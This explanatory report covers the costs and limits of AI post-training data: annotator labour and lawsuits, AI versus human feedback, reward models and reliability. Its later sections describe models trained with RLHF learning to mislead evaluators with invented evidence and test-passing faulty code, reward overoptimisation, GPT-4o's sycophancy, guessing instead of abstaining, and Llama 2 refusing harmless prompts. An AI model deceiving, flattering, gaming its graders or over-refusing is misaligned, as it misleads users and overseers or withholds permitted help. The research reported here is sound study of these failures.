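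Professionals also complain that they are training their own replacements. In the union survey, 52 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. Several people in Dzieza's account had lost work to AI before they began training it, including a tutor whose company had replaced him with a chatbot. But one senior rater in the survey expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates and thought it could never truly replace the rater's own skills.

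Training work can run out even if the profession survives. One linguist wrote three or four rubrics a week for a year, until models improved so much that he struggled to find a single question they couldn't answer. His project ended, and five months later he was still without work. Buyers value a task less once a model can do it, so high hourly pay may have to make up for a short career.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worries that companies will play workers off against one another, so that each sells their expertise before someone else sells it for less. He suggests organisations like unions that would own data collectively and bargain over its price. Secrecy clauses make bargaining harder, because annotators who can't describe their experience have trouble using it to ask for higher pay. Ordinary unions have had some success. In 2024, people who worked on Google's help pages for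 the contractor Accenture won an agreement that requires 30 days' notice of layoffs and bans keystroke monitoring.

### Lawsuits and new rules

In the United States, the main legal question is whether annotators are independent contractors or employees. California generally treats workers as employees unless the company can show three things: that it doesn't control how they work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that they run an independent trade. The second condition looks especially difficult for a data vendor to meet, since annotation is its business.

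No court has had to decide the question in the most prominent case. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, brought a class action against Scale AI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that the company recruited people by promising $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million, the law firm King & Siegel reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. That is about 1.4 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, and probably much less than employing its annotators would cost.

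Other cases will test the same issue. Dzieza counted three class actions over misclassification against Mercor in the six months to March 2026, and workers have also sued Surge AI. The suits that followed Mercor's data breach are separate and mainly concern personal information. In Europe, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026, alleging unlawful surveillance of Outlier's workers (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

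The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further than a settlement can. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human, not an algorithm, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive covers work done in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it can cover an American vendor's annotators in Spain but not those in Kenya.

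The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, is trying to fill that gap. In June 2025 its annual conference decided to set new standards on platform work through a binding convention and a more detailed recommendation, and left the final negotiation to the June 2026 conference. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which often takes years. Until many have ratified it, vendors can respond to stricter rules in one country by recruiting in another. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that this makes annotators easier to replace than Uber drivers, who have to be in the city where they work.

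### What higher pay would add to the price

Pay makes up about two-thirds of the price of an item, so a 10 percent raise increases the price by about 7 percent if the vendor's other costs stay the same. The table applies this calculation to the two examples from the unit-cost formula. The middle row is for a vendor that pays for all the screening, waiting and rejected work in the ten-week example above, which raises the wage bill by 30 percent.

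| Change in pay | Comparison | Expert RL task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.40 | $1,290 |
| 10 percent raise | $10.00 | $1,370 |
| Pay for screening, waiting and rejected work | $11.30 | $1,550 |
| Double pay | $15.60 | $2,140 |

If the vendor raises its overhead in proportion to pay, prices rise by the same 10, 30 or 100 percent as pay. Even so, the sums are small for a leading developer. If Mercor gave every contractor a 10 percent raise, it would cost about $146 million a year, spread across all its customers. OpenAI forecast spending about 130 times that on research and development computing in 2026. Paying Sama's workers $2 an hour more would have doubled their wages and added about $32,000 to the $200,000 contracts.

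A vendor would find it hard to raise pay on its own. Only about half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk, and a vendor that charges 20 percent more than its rivals may lose a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Developers would have to fund the raise, or a rule would have to require it of every vendor.

Better pay could also recover some of its cost by reducing waste. In the comparison example, where buyers keep 80 percent of the items, a 10 percent raise pays for itself if they can keep a little over 85 percent. A raise might not have that effect, because higher pay does not fix bad instructions or impossible deadlines. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model could not handle, and the time allowed for each fell from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help write the requests.

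## How far can AI feedback replace human judgement?

Having a model judge which of two answers is better costs a cent or two, while a person's judgement costs from ten cents to several dollars. For everyday tasks, a few hundred dollars spent on AI feedback now produces a better small assistant than the same money spent on human feedback. But the gains level off early, and the best results come from adding a small amount of human judgement where the labelling model is most likely to be wrong.

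### How a model labels a comparison

In the basic procedure, a model does the annotator's job. A developer gives a capable model a prompt, two candidate answers and instructions for choosing between them, and the model returns its choice. The resulting record has the same form as a human comparison, so it can be used to train a reward model or be used directly in DPO.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the best-known version of AI feedback, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They did this in two stages, both using a "constitution", a short list of principles written in plain language.

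The first stage produces demonstrations. A model that already follows instructions answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers then show it one of the principles and ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer. They repeat this with other principles, and the rewritten answers become the training examples for SFT.

The second stage produces comparisons. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a labelling model reads both, together with a principle, and chooses A or B. The researchers record the probability it gives to each letter, which preserves its uncertainty. If $p$ is the probability of A and $m$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for one comparison is

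$$L = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary reward-model loss. With $p = 0.6$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ is also 0.6, so the reward model learns to score A only slightly higher. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

People still wrote the principles and supplied the comparisons that taught the assistant to be helpful. Bai and colleagues wanted to save time as well as labour. With their method, a developer that changes its mind about what counts as harmful can edit a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone.

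When a model compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one comes first. To reduce this effect, researchers ask the same question many times, shuffle the order of the answers and keep the majority choice. If the model always picks the first answer, its votes will split about evenly, which shows that it doesn't consistently favour either answer.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee and colleagues at Google, estimated that an AI label for a pair of Reddit summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. These estimates left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labelling model. By 2026, a single AI vote on the same kind of material cost about $0.0006, a hundredth of the 2023 estimate for an AI label.

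The instructions given to a labelling model also affect the assistant trained on its labels. Lee and colleagues trained one assistant on labels from a bare prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked the labelling model to reason first. The second assistant won 59 percent of direct comparisons with the first, or 55 percent after correcting for length.

### What a fixed budget buys

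In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared human and AI labels bought with equal budgets, because comparing equal numbers of labels hides the difference in price. They trained three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the comparisons.

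To make the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 played a user with a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two candidate answers. Qwen 3, with 32 billion parameters, then voted 32 times on each pair, with the order of the answers shuffled. Judging accounted for about 99 percent of the cost, so fewer votes would have made the data much cheaper still.

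| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a synthetic example | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Assumed cost of a human example | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Synthetic examples for $1,000 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| Human examples for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| Result at equal budgets, $100 to $1,000 | Synthetic data matched or beat human data | Synthetic data won |
| Best human data at $13,000 against the synthetic peak | Ahead for Llama and Qwen, behind for Olmo | Behind for all three models |

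Banerjee and colleagues measured success by win rate, the share of test prompts on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The first few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement. More data added little and sometimes did harm. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. The researchers think this is probably because every example came from the same small generator and the same judge, so each additional example added less new information.

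With human data, by contrast, a few hundred examples barely helped and could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 already summarised fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41 percent, but this fell to 20 percent after training on 230 human examples. It took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover, and 12,000, costing $15,600, to reach 53 percent. That was still below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

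Mixing the two sources didn't help either. The researchers split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95 to 99 percent going to human data, and no mixture had a higher average win rate than the better source alone. On summarisation, Llama scored 52 to 56 percent with the mixtures, 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with synthetic data. Lee and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when an assistant trained on both kinds of feedback won slightly less than half of its comparisons with one trained on human feedback alone.

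Human data also varied widely in quality. One of the datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Training on it made all three models less helpful, even after the researchers filtered the data. A comment may be popular because it was funny or posted early, not because it was helpful, so these votes are a poor substitute for the judgement of annotators with clear instructions.

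### Testing the fixed-budget result

The comparison depends most on the assumed price of human data. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per example, but actual prices vary much more. At $0.10, the lowest estimate from Liu and colleagues, the 10,000 human examples would have cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and human data would have produced better helpfulness results at that budget for two of the three models. At the $5 to $20 that Lambert estimated for Meta's comparisons, the same examples would have cost $50,000 to $200,000. For a budget of a few hundred dollars, synthetic data would still be the better choice at any of these prices except perhaps the lowest.

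The use of an AI judge is a more serious weakness, because the judge may favour habits that a model learned from another model's labels. The researchers reduced this risk by using different models for labelling and for the final test. Two of them also judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the AI judge 72 and 76 percent of the time, and with each other 80 percent. On summarisation, they agreed with the judge 78 and 66 percent of the time, and with each other only 60 percent. These results are reassuring but rest on only 100 comparisons.

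Synthetic data also had an advantage in format. The researchers gave the generator a sample conversation from the Anthropic dataset used for the helpfulness test, and filtered its output to a similar length. The best human dataset, Nvidia's HelpSteer3, has much longer conversations. But format can't explain the whole result, because Anthropic's own human data matched the test at least as well and did worse than HelpSteer3, and the human summaries came from the same collection as the test summaries.

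Some of the human datasets are old, and their age may matter more than their format. Training begins by imitating the preferred answers, and those in the summarisation data date from 2020, so training on the human data meant learning from weaker writing as well as from human judgements. A fairer test of judgement alone would have people and a model label the same new answers.

Finally, all the models were small. A stronger generator and judge might raise the point at which synthetic data stops helping, and a larger assistant might make better use of human data. The study is good evidence for a small team with a few hundred dollars to spend, but much weaker evidence for a leading developer trying to improve an already capable assistant.

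### Aiming human effort at the hard cases

*Human or Synthetic?* combined human and synthetic examples without regard to which ones most needed a human label. Human labels work much better when researchers choose which examples receive them.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find AI labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and the researchers train the reward model on these labels. They then score the same answers with it and subtract the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern, while a small or negative one means that it fits poorly, even though the reward model was trained on it.

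The researchers reverse the labels with the most negative margins, since these are very likely to be wrong, and send the next most doubtful ones to people. In the next round of training, they count each human label several times and leave out many of the uncertain AI labels. After a few rounds, the reward model labels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, human labels for 6 percent of the comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7 percent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Without human labels, accuracy from the same process stayed at about 75 percent on both datasets after five rounds. The researchers also used DPO to train assistants on each set of labels and measured how often the assistants beat a model trained only with SFT.

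| Labels used for DPO (AI labels from GPT-4o) | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels for hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selective method even beat fully human labels, perhaps because it also removed some human mistakes. The margin is only two or three points, however, and an AI judge decided the winners. The human labels came from the existing datasets, so the experiment didn't measure how long annotators need for the hard cases. If $f$ is the share of comparisons that people label and $k$ is how much longer these take than average ones, the cost per comparison is roughly

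$$c_{\text{AI}} + f \times k \times c_{\text{human}}$$

If an AI label costs $0.01, a human label costs $1.30 and $f$ is 6 percent, this comes to about 9 cents when the hard cases take no longer than others. If they take three times as long, it comes to about 24 cents, less than a fifth of the cost of labelling everything by hand.

Liu and colleagues used selective human work on a much larger scale for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million comparisons in the training set, or under 2 percent. The true number may be much lower, because the pace they report, 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, would total only 80,000 to 120,000.

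The team started with a small set of carefully checked human labels. In each of eight rounds, they found the comparisons that the current reward model got wrong and searched a large unchecked pool for similar ones. Several language models then labelled these, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After the last round, the team processed the remaining millions of comparisons without annotators, using a reward model trained only on human-checked data to help decide which labels to keep.

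The version with human guidance averaged 83 across the benchmarks by the eighth round, while a version that relied only on models levelled off at 74 to 75. In a separate test of the first round, human filtering raised the starting score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Showing the language models relevant human examples recovered part of the difference at almost no extra cost.

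The human annotators here had help from search engines and chatbots. People without AI tools agreed with the team's checked labels on 81 percent of objective questions and 76 percent of subjective ones. Models alone agreed on 75 and 63 percent, and models guided by human examples agreed on 93 and 84 percent. This comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because the same annotators produced both the examples and the labels used for scoring. Even so, the useful question for a buyer is probably which cases need a person and what tools that person should have.

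### Splitting the budget between demonstrations and later training

A developer also has to divide its annotation budget between demonstrations for SFT and data for the reinforcement-learning stage, which here includes DPO. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested five splits, from none of the budget for SFT to all of it, on models with up to 14 billion weights. The tests covered mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, mostly with up to 15,000 examples.

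They looked for all the splits that came close to the best one. If $P(r)$ is the score when a share $r$ of the budget goes to SFT, a split is near-optimal when

$$P(r) \geq (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r')$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss the developer will accept. At 10 percent, the near-optimal splits covered 55 to 75 percent of the possible range for most tasks. A 10 percent loss is quite generous, since it would count a score of 72 as close to 80. But a small model can also help find a good split at a stricter tolerance. When the researchers tried the five splits on the smallest model in a family and took the middle of its near-optimal range, the choice was within 5 percent of the best for a larger model in 94 percent of cases.

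The result held when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons, and the acceptable range generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. A developer can therefore base the split partly on practical matters, such as which annotators are available. The choice between human and AI labels affects the budget far more. Wang and colleagues put a human label at $0.50 to $1.00 and a cheap synthetic one at $0.001, so the same money buys at least 500 times as many synthetic labels.

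They also estimate that training on one example costs at most $0.0003, less than a thousandth of the price of a human label. The estimate covers short examples and models with up to 8 billion weights. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, computing can cost more than the task itself, according to Mechanize's estimate.

### When a reusable grader pays off

A comparison judges one pair of answers, whereas a test or rubric can score any number of attempts. People write it once, and a program or model applies it for as long as the task is useful. A developer therefore pays a fixed cost at the start and very little for each score. If $F$ is the cost of writing and checking the grader, $h$ the cost of a human score and $g$ the cost of an automatic one, the grader becomes cheaper after

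$$N = \frac{F}{h - g}$$

attempts. In the example below, an expert on $150 an hour spends four hours on a rubric, which comes to $900 with 50 percent overhead, and each automatic score costs a cent. All the figures are assumptions. The last column doubles the fixed cost because the model has found a loophole and the expert has to write the rubric again.

| Who would otherwise score the attempts | Cost per human score | Break-even | Break-even after a rewrite |
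|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, quick judgement | $0.50 | About 1,840 attempts | About 3,670 |
| Annotator, five-minute judgement | $3.10 | About 290 | About 580 |
| Expert, ten-minute judgement | $37.50 | 24 | 48 |

At the 320 attempts per task that Mechanize assumes, the rubric easily pays for itself if it replaces an expert and barely pays for itself if it replaces an ordinary annotator. It would not be worth writing to replace crowdworkers on a single task. AI graders also save time, because people can't score thousands of attempts without holding up a training run.

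The saving grows if one rule covers many tasks. In Ball's example, a hospital allows only certain drugs, and an expert can write that rule once instead of writing reference answers to 10,000 questions. Ball claims that reusable specifications cost 5 to 20 times less than annotating each example. With the $3.10 annotator and the $900 rubric, a fivefold saving would take about 1,500 attempts and a twentyfold saving about 6,200. This makes the claim plausible for rules that a developer uses thousands of times, but it comes from a company that promotes the method.

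Ball cites research in which simple rules could check the answers to about 60 percent of mathematical problems and 45 percent of questions from a wider range of fields. A model has to interpret the other answers accurately. In Ball's pilot studies, the method was no better than RLHF when models extracted the relevant facts correctly less than 85 percent of the time, and consistently better when they did so more than 90 percent of the time. Ball also accepts that judging humour and beauty still requires people's preferences.

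A reusable grader repeats its mistakes, so a faulty rubric affects all 320 attempts, whereas a tired annotator's misjudgement affects one record. Some of the money saved on scoring should therefore be spent on testing the grader before training starts.

### Where AI feedback falls short

An assistant that learns only from a model's judgements has trouble learning distinctions that model can't make. This explains why accuracy stayed at about 75 percent without human labels in the work by Xu and colleagues, and why the purely automatic version of Skywork's process levelled off. This limit varies by subject. Liu and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than their annotators in mathematics and coding. Their labelling models' combined votes scored higher than their best reward model on correctness (89.6 against 87.2 on one benchmark) but lower on human preferences (75.7 against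 79.8).

These ceilings also depend on when the researchers ran their studies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the judge in *Human or Synthetic?* was a fairly small open model. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, especially on questions with a right answer. It is less clear that they would get much better at predicting tastes on which people disagree.

More votes can't remove errors that all the votes share. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has the reverse. Noise averages out over many judgements, but bias doesn't. If the errors in any two votes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes reduce noise only as much as

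$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 32 votes are worth about two. Three people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are worth 2.5. In *Human or Synthetic?*, the labelling model's votes matched its own majority 92 percent of the time on helpfulness, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives a good example of an error shared by two models. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. The cheaper labels produced better classifiers in three out of four cases. But on comments about border control, GPT-5.2 and a second model, Qwen 3.5, both found far more hostility than people did. The gap was 45 to 63 percentage points across all the instructions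 and settings the researchers used. Few comments were about border control, so the error hardly affected the overall scores.

Better instructions corrected some of the other errors. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single judgement, it flagged comments about welfare and economic competition 29 percentage points more often than people did. The gap almost disappeared when they split the task into two questions, asking whether the comment mentioned immigrants and then whether it was hostile to them. The same change had improved agreement among the human annotators.

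Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11 to 30 percent of their errors with more than 90 percent confidence, compared with 2 to 14 percent for those trained on human labels. This could be a problem for selective human labelling, in which people usually check the uncertain cases for mistakes. A developer would need to send people some random and apparently easy cases as well.

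Local knowledge can be hard to put into instructions. One comment in the TikTok data combined a line about accepting people as they are, the word *Leitkultur* and an emoji that suggested sarcasm. *Leitkultur* is a loaded German term for a dominant national culture, and a reader has to know the political argument to guess which half of the comment the writer was mocking. Classifiers trained on human labels misclassified it too, so using human labels does not guarantee a correct result. The six annotators all lived in Germany and were mostly white, and a different group might have labelled comments differently.

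There is little evidence on how well AI feedback works in languages other than English or in other cultures. *Human or Synthetic?* used only English, and more than 95 percent of Liu and colleagues' comparisons were in English. These results don't show that AI feedback would work as well in Swahili, or for an assistant that has to follow local law.

In specialist work, Xu and colleagues point out, a company's own experts may be the only people allowed to see all its data, so an outside developer can't easily find the cases its instructions don't cover. The cases that are hard for a labelling model are often the most valuable for adapting an assistant to a specialist job. But Liu and colleagues found that ordinary annotators couldn't judge many technical questions, while models with search tools could. In such fields, the realistic alternative to AI feedback is an expensive expert rather than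 a crowdworker.

### Does AI feedback remove human labour or reuse it?

AI feedback depends on human labour that its price doesn't include. The models that wrote and judged the examples in *Human or Synthetic?* had already been through post-training, and the cent or two per example covers only the cost of running them. Bai and colleagues needed human comparisons to make their assistant helpful before it could criticise its own answers.

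The human work behind a labelling model doesn't have to be repeated for each new label, so the labour per label falls as the model is used more. If that work cost $50 million, roughly Lambert's minimum estimate for all of Llama 3.1's post-training, it would add 5 cents to each of a billion answers and judgements, several times the price of a synthetic example. Spread over 100 billion, it would add a twentieth of a cent to each. For a widely used model, the inherited labour per label is probably very small.

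AI feedback can leave annotators worse off. A developer pays them once for a judgement but can keep using what its model learned from it, including to label data it would otherwise have paid them to label. If the labelling model belongs to another company, the developer also benefits from that company's spending on annotators.

Earlier human work doesn't meet every new need, though. When a developer wants a new skill or changes its rules, someone still has to decide what a good answer is and check that the labelling model applies that standard correctly. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first but expects larger operations to add human data eventually. Mercor's sales kept growing in 2026, when AI labels were already very cheap. The most likely explanation is that developers now buy less routine comparison work and more of the expert tasks, rubrics and checking that models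 can't yet do reliably by themselves.

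## How much reliability does more post-training buy?

The first good feedback makes an assistant much more reliable, and each further dollar spent on feedback improves it less. Eventually, more training on the same feedback makes the assistant worse. The gain also depends on the kind of reliability a developer wants. For example, training on comparisons between responses works quite well for teaching an assistant to decline dangerous requests, but it can also teach the assistant to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

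### What reliability consists of

An assistant can do well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to measure at least five things separately.

| Part of reliability | What to measure | Feedback that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Share of stated requirements that the answer meets | Programs where a requirement is checkable, comparisons elsewhere |
| Factual accuracy | Share of all questions answered correctly | Questions with known answers |
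| Admitting ignorance | How often the model guesses wrongly instead of abstaining | Scores that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions |
| Declining harmful requests | Harmful requests accepted, and harmless ones refused | Comparisons that cover both |
| Consistency over long tasks | Share of tasks finished without a serious mistake, over repeated attempts | RL tasks |

Consistency is especially hard to achieve because small error rates add up. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one mistake spoils the task, it will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 90 percent of the time. On one data-analysis test, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gives credit only if a model succeeds in all five attempts at a task. A model with a 90 percent chance on each attempt would get credit 59 percent of the time.

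Tests of reward models give indirect evidence of what comparisons teach, since an assistant can't learn a distinction that its reward model can't make. Liu and colleagues compared their own reward models with leading rivals on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The models scored 84 to 97 on safety, 58 to 88 on factual accuracy and 37 to 68 on precise instructions.

This pattern makes sense because a reader can usually see that an answer is dangerous, but checking that every sentence starts with the letter g takes patience, and a program does it better. Lambert describes a way to produce comparisons for such instructions without annotators. A developer asks a model for a poem twice, with and without the instruction, and marks the one written with the instruction as preferred.

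Too much safety training can also make an assistant refuse harmless requests. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's researchers kept the helpfulness data fixed and gradually added safety data. Safety improved and average helpfulness hardly changed. But with all the safety data, the assistant refused 27 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with about 0.05 percent of ordinary ones, so testing only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem.

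Admitting ignorance is hard to teach with comparisons because an annotator can't see whether the model knew the answer. Suppose that a guess is right with probability $p$, and that the annotator notices a wrong guess with probability $c$. If the annotator prefers "I don't know" only when they notice a mistake, the guess wins with probability

$$1 - (1-p)\,c$$

If a guess is right 30 percent of the time ($p = 0.3$) and annotators catch 40 percent of wrong guesses ($c = 0.4$), the guess wins 72 percent of comparisons, so training encourages guessing. To reverse this, annotators would have to catch more than 71 percent of wrong guesses, which takes more time and often a specialist.

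### Returns to more and better data

Llama 2 is one of the best-documented cases of a company buying feedback in bulk. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that a modest number of careful ones worked better than millions from outside sources. It collected comparisons in 14 batches, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate when collection ended. By the third of five training rounds, Meta's reward models rated the assistant above ChatGPT for both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4, which Meta hadn't trained, also rated the final version above ChatGPT, though by a smaller margin.

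As the assistant improved, its answers became more alike, so individual comparisons became less informative. The helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice about 81 percent of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, close to chance, when the difference was negligible.

New rounds of training could also undo earlier gains. Meta trained the third version of its assistant only on answers from the second, and it got worse at writing rhymes. Meta then added back the best answers from all earlier rounds. Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training too, so maintaining an assistant is a recurring cost.

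In more recent experiments, the quality of comparisons mattered much more than the quantity. Using 290,000 curated comparisons from an early version of Liu and colleagues' dataset, 1.8 percent of the set's 16 million, a reward model with 8 billion weights beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. The 12 million unchecked comparisons mentioned earlier had added almost nothing.

The team also reversed the labels on some of the comparisons its process had discarded and added them to the training data, which raised the reward model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels must have favoured the worse response, and a developer who bought them would have paid to make its model worse.

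These are scores for reward models, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee an equally improved assistant. *Human or Synthetic?* tested assistants directly, and the returns fell quickly there too. Besides Olmo's decline on helpfulness, Llama's summaries got steadily worse as spending on synthetic data rose from $300 to $1,000. The share of summaries that stopped mid-sentence grew from 1.6 to 8.1 percent.

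### Annotator disagreement

Returns fall partly because people often disagree about which answer is better. *Human or Synthetic?* cites an early Anthropic dataset of helpfulness comparisons in which raw agreement was 63 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if people chose at random.

Rearranging the earlier formula for two annotators who each pick the better answer with probability $q$, and who agree at a rate of $a$, gives

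$$(2q-1)^2 = 2a - 1$$

The left side roughly measures the value of a noisy label relative to a perfect one. At 63 percent agreement it is 0.26, so 100,000 comparisons are worth about 26,000 error-free ones. At the 73 percent that InstructGPT's contractors reached, they are worth about 46,000. In Ball's small study, naming the criteria raised agreement from 63 to 85 percent, which by this rule would make each label 2.7 times as valuable. Rewriting the instructions is almost certainly cheaper than buying 2.7 times as many labels.

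Even perfect labels have diminishing returns. Random error falls roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. At the $9.40 per comparison from the earlier example, a developer with 50,000 comparisons has spent $470,000 and would have to spend another $1.4 million to halve the error.

### Answers that sound right

Annotators also share some mistakes, and buying more comparisons only reinforces them. Lambert lists biases towards flattery, long answers and certain formatting, and notes that the opening of an answer can have too much influence. Length and formatting biases are relatively easy to detect and correct, but flattery is harder because it reflects human weaknesses that few developers think to mention in their instructions.

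Reward models can learn these biases. One test in Liu and colleagues' comparison pairs a better answer in a plain style with a worse one in a more polished style. Four of the nine earlier open reward models did worse than chance, picking the better answer less than half the time. The team's own 8-billion-weight model scored 86.5 percent, which suggests that carefully prepared data can remove much of the problem.

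In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems, some produced before RLHF and some after. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them.

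Rewarding approval was enough to teach the models to mislead, although the researchers had not intended this. The models were small, and reviewers would have caught more mistakes with more time, but paid annotators are often in a hurry too.

In a later study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated an assistant's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed it. Assistants trained on these delayed ratings served users' interests better than those trained on immediate ratings. Each delayed rating is more expensive, though, because someone or something has to work out the consequences first.

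### Optimising too hard

A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning exploits its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges, because people couldn't have judged enough answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then optimised assistants against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores peaked and then fell.

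For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the true gain in quality:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the assistant $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce quality as $d$ grows. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

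In the invented example below, $\alpha$ is 1 for both reward models, and better data has reduced $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3.

| Distance from the start, $d$ | True gain with the weaker reward model | True gain with the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 15 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

With the weaker reward model, quality peaks at a distance of about 4.5, and by 15 the assistant is worse than before training began. The better reward model raises the peak gain by 72 percent, from 1.8 to 3.1, but only if the developer trains for longer. If training stops at 4.5, the gain is 2.5. Better data and more computing therefore increase each other's value.

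Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so buying very few comparisons may achieve almost nothing. In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the peak. The reward model's own scores are still rising at the peak, so a developer needs fresh human judgements to know when to stop.

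The problem may persist. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wants. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect if a developer had optimised too hard against its graders.

### The GPT-4o flattery case

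In April 2025, additional feedback made GPT-4o, one of the most widely used assistants, worse. OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the changes were released together, the account doesn't isolate how much the thumbs data contributed.

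An extra signal could favour flattery over honesty if it has enough weight. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on user ratings. The honest answer scores half a point higher overall if both signals have equal weight, but the flattering answer scores half a point higher if user ratings have three times the weight.

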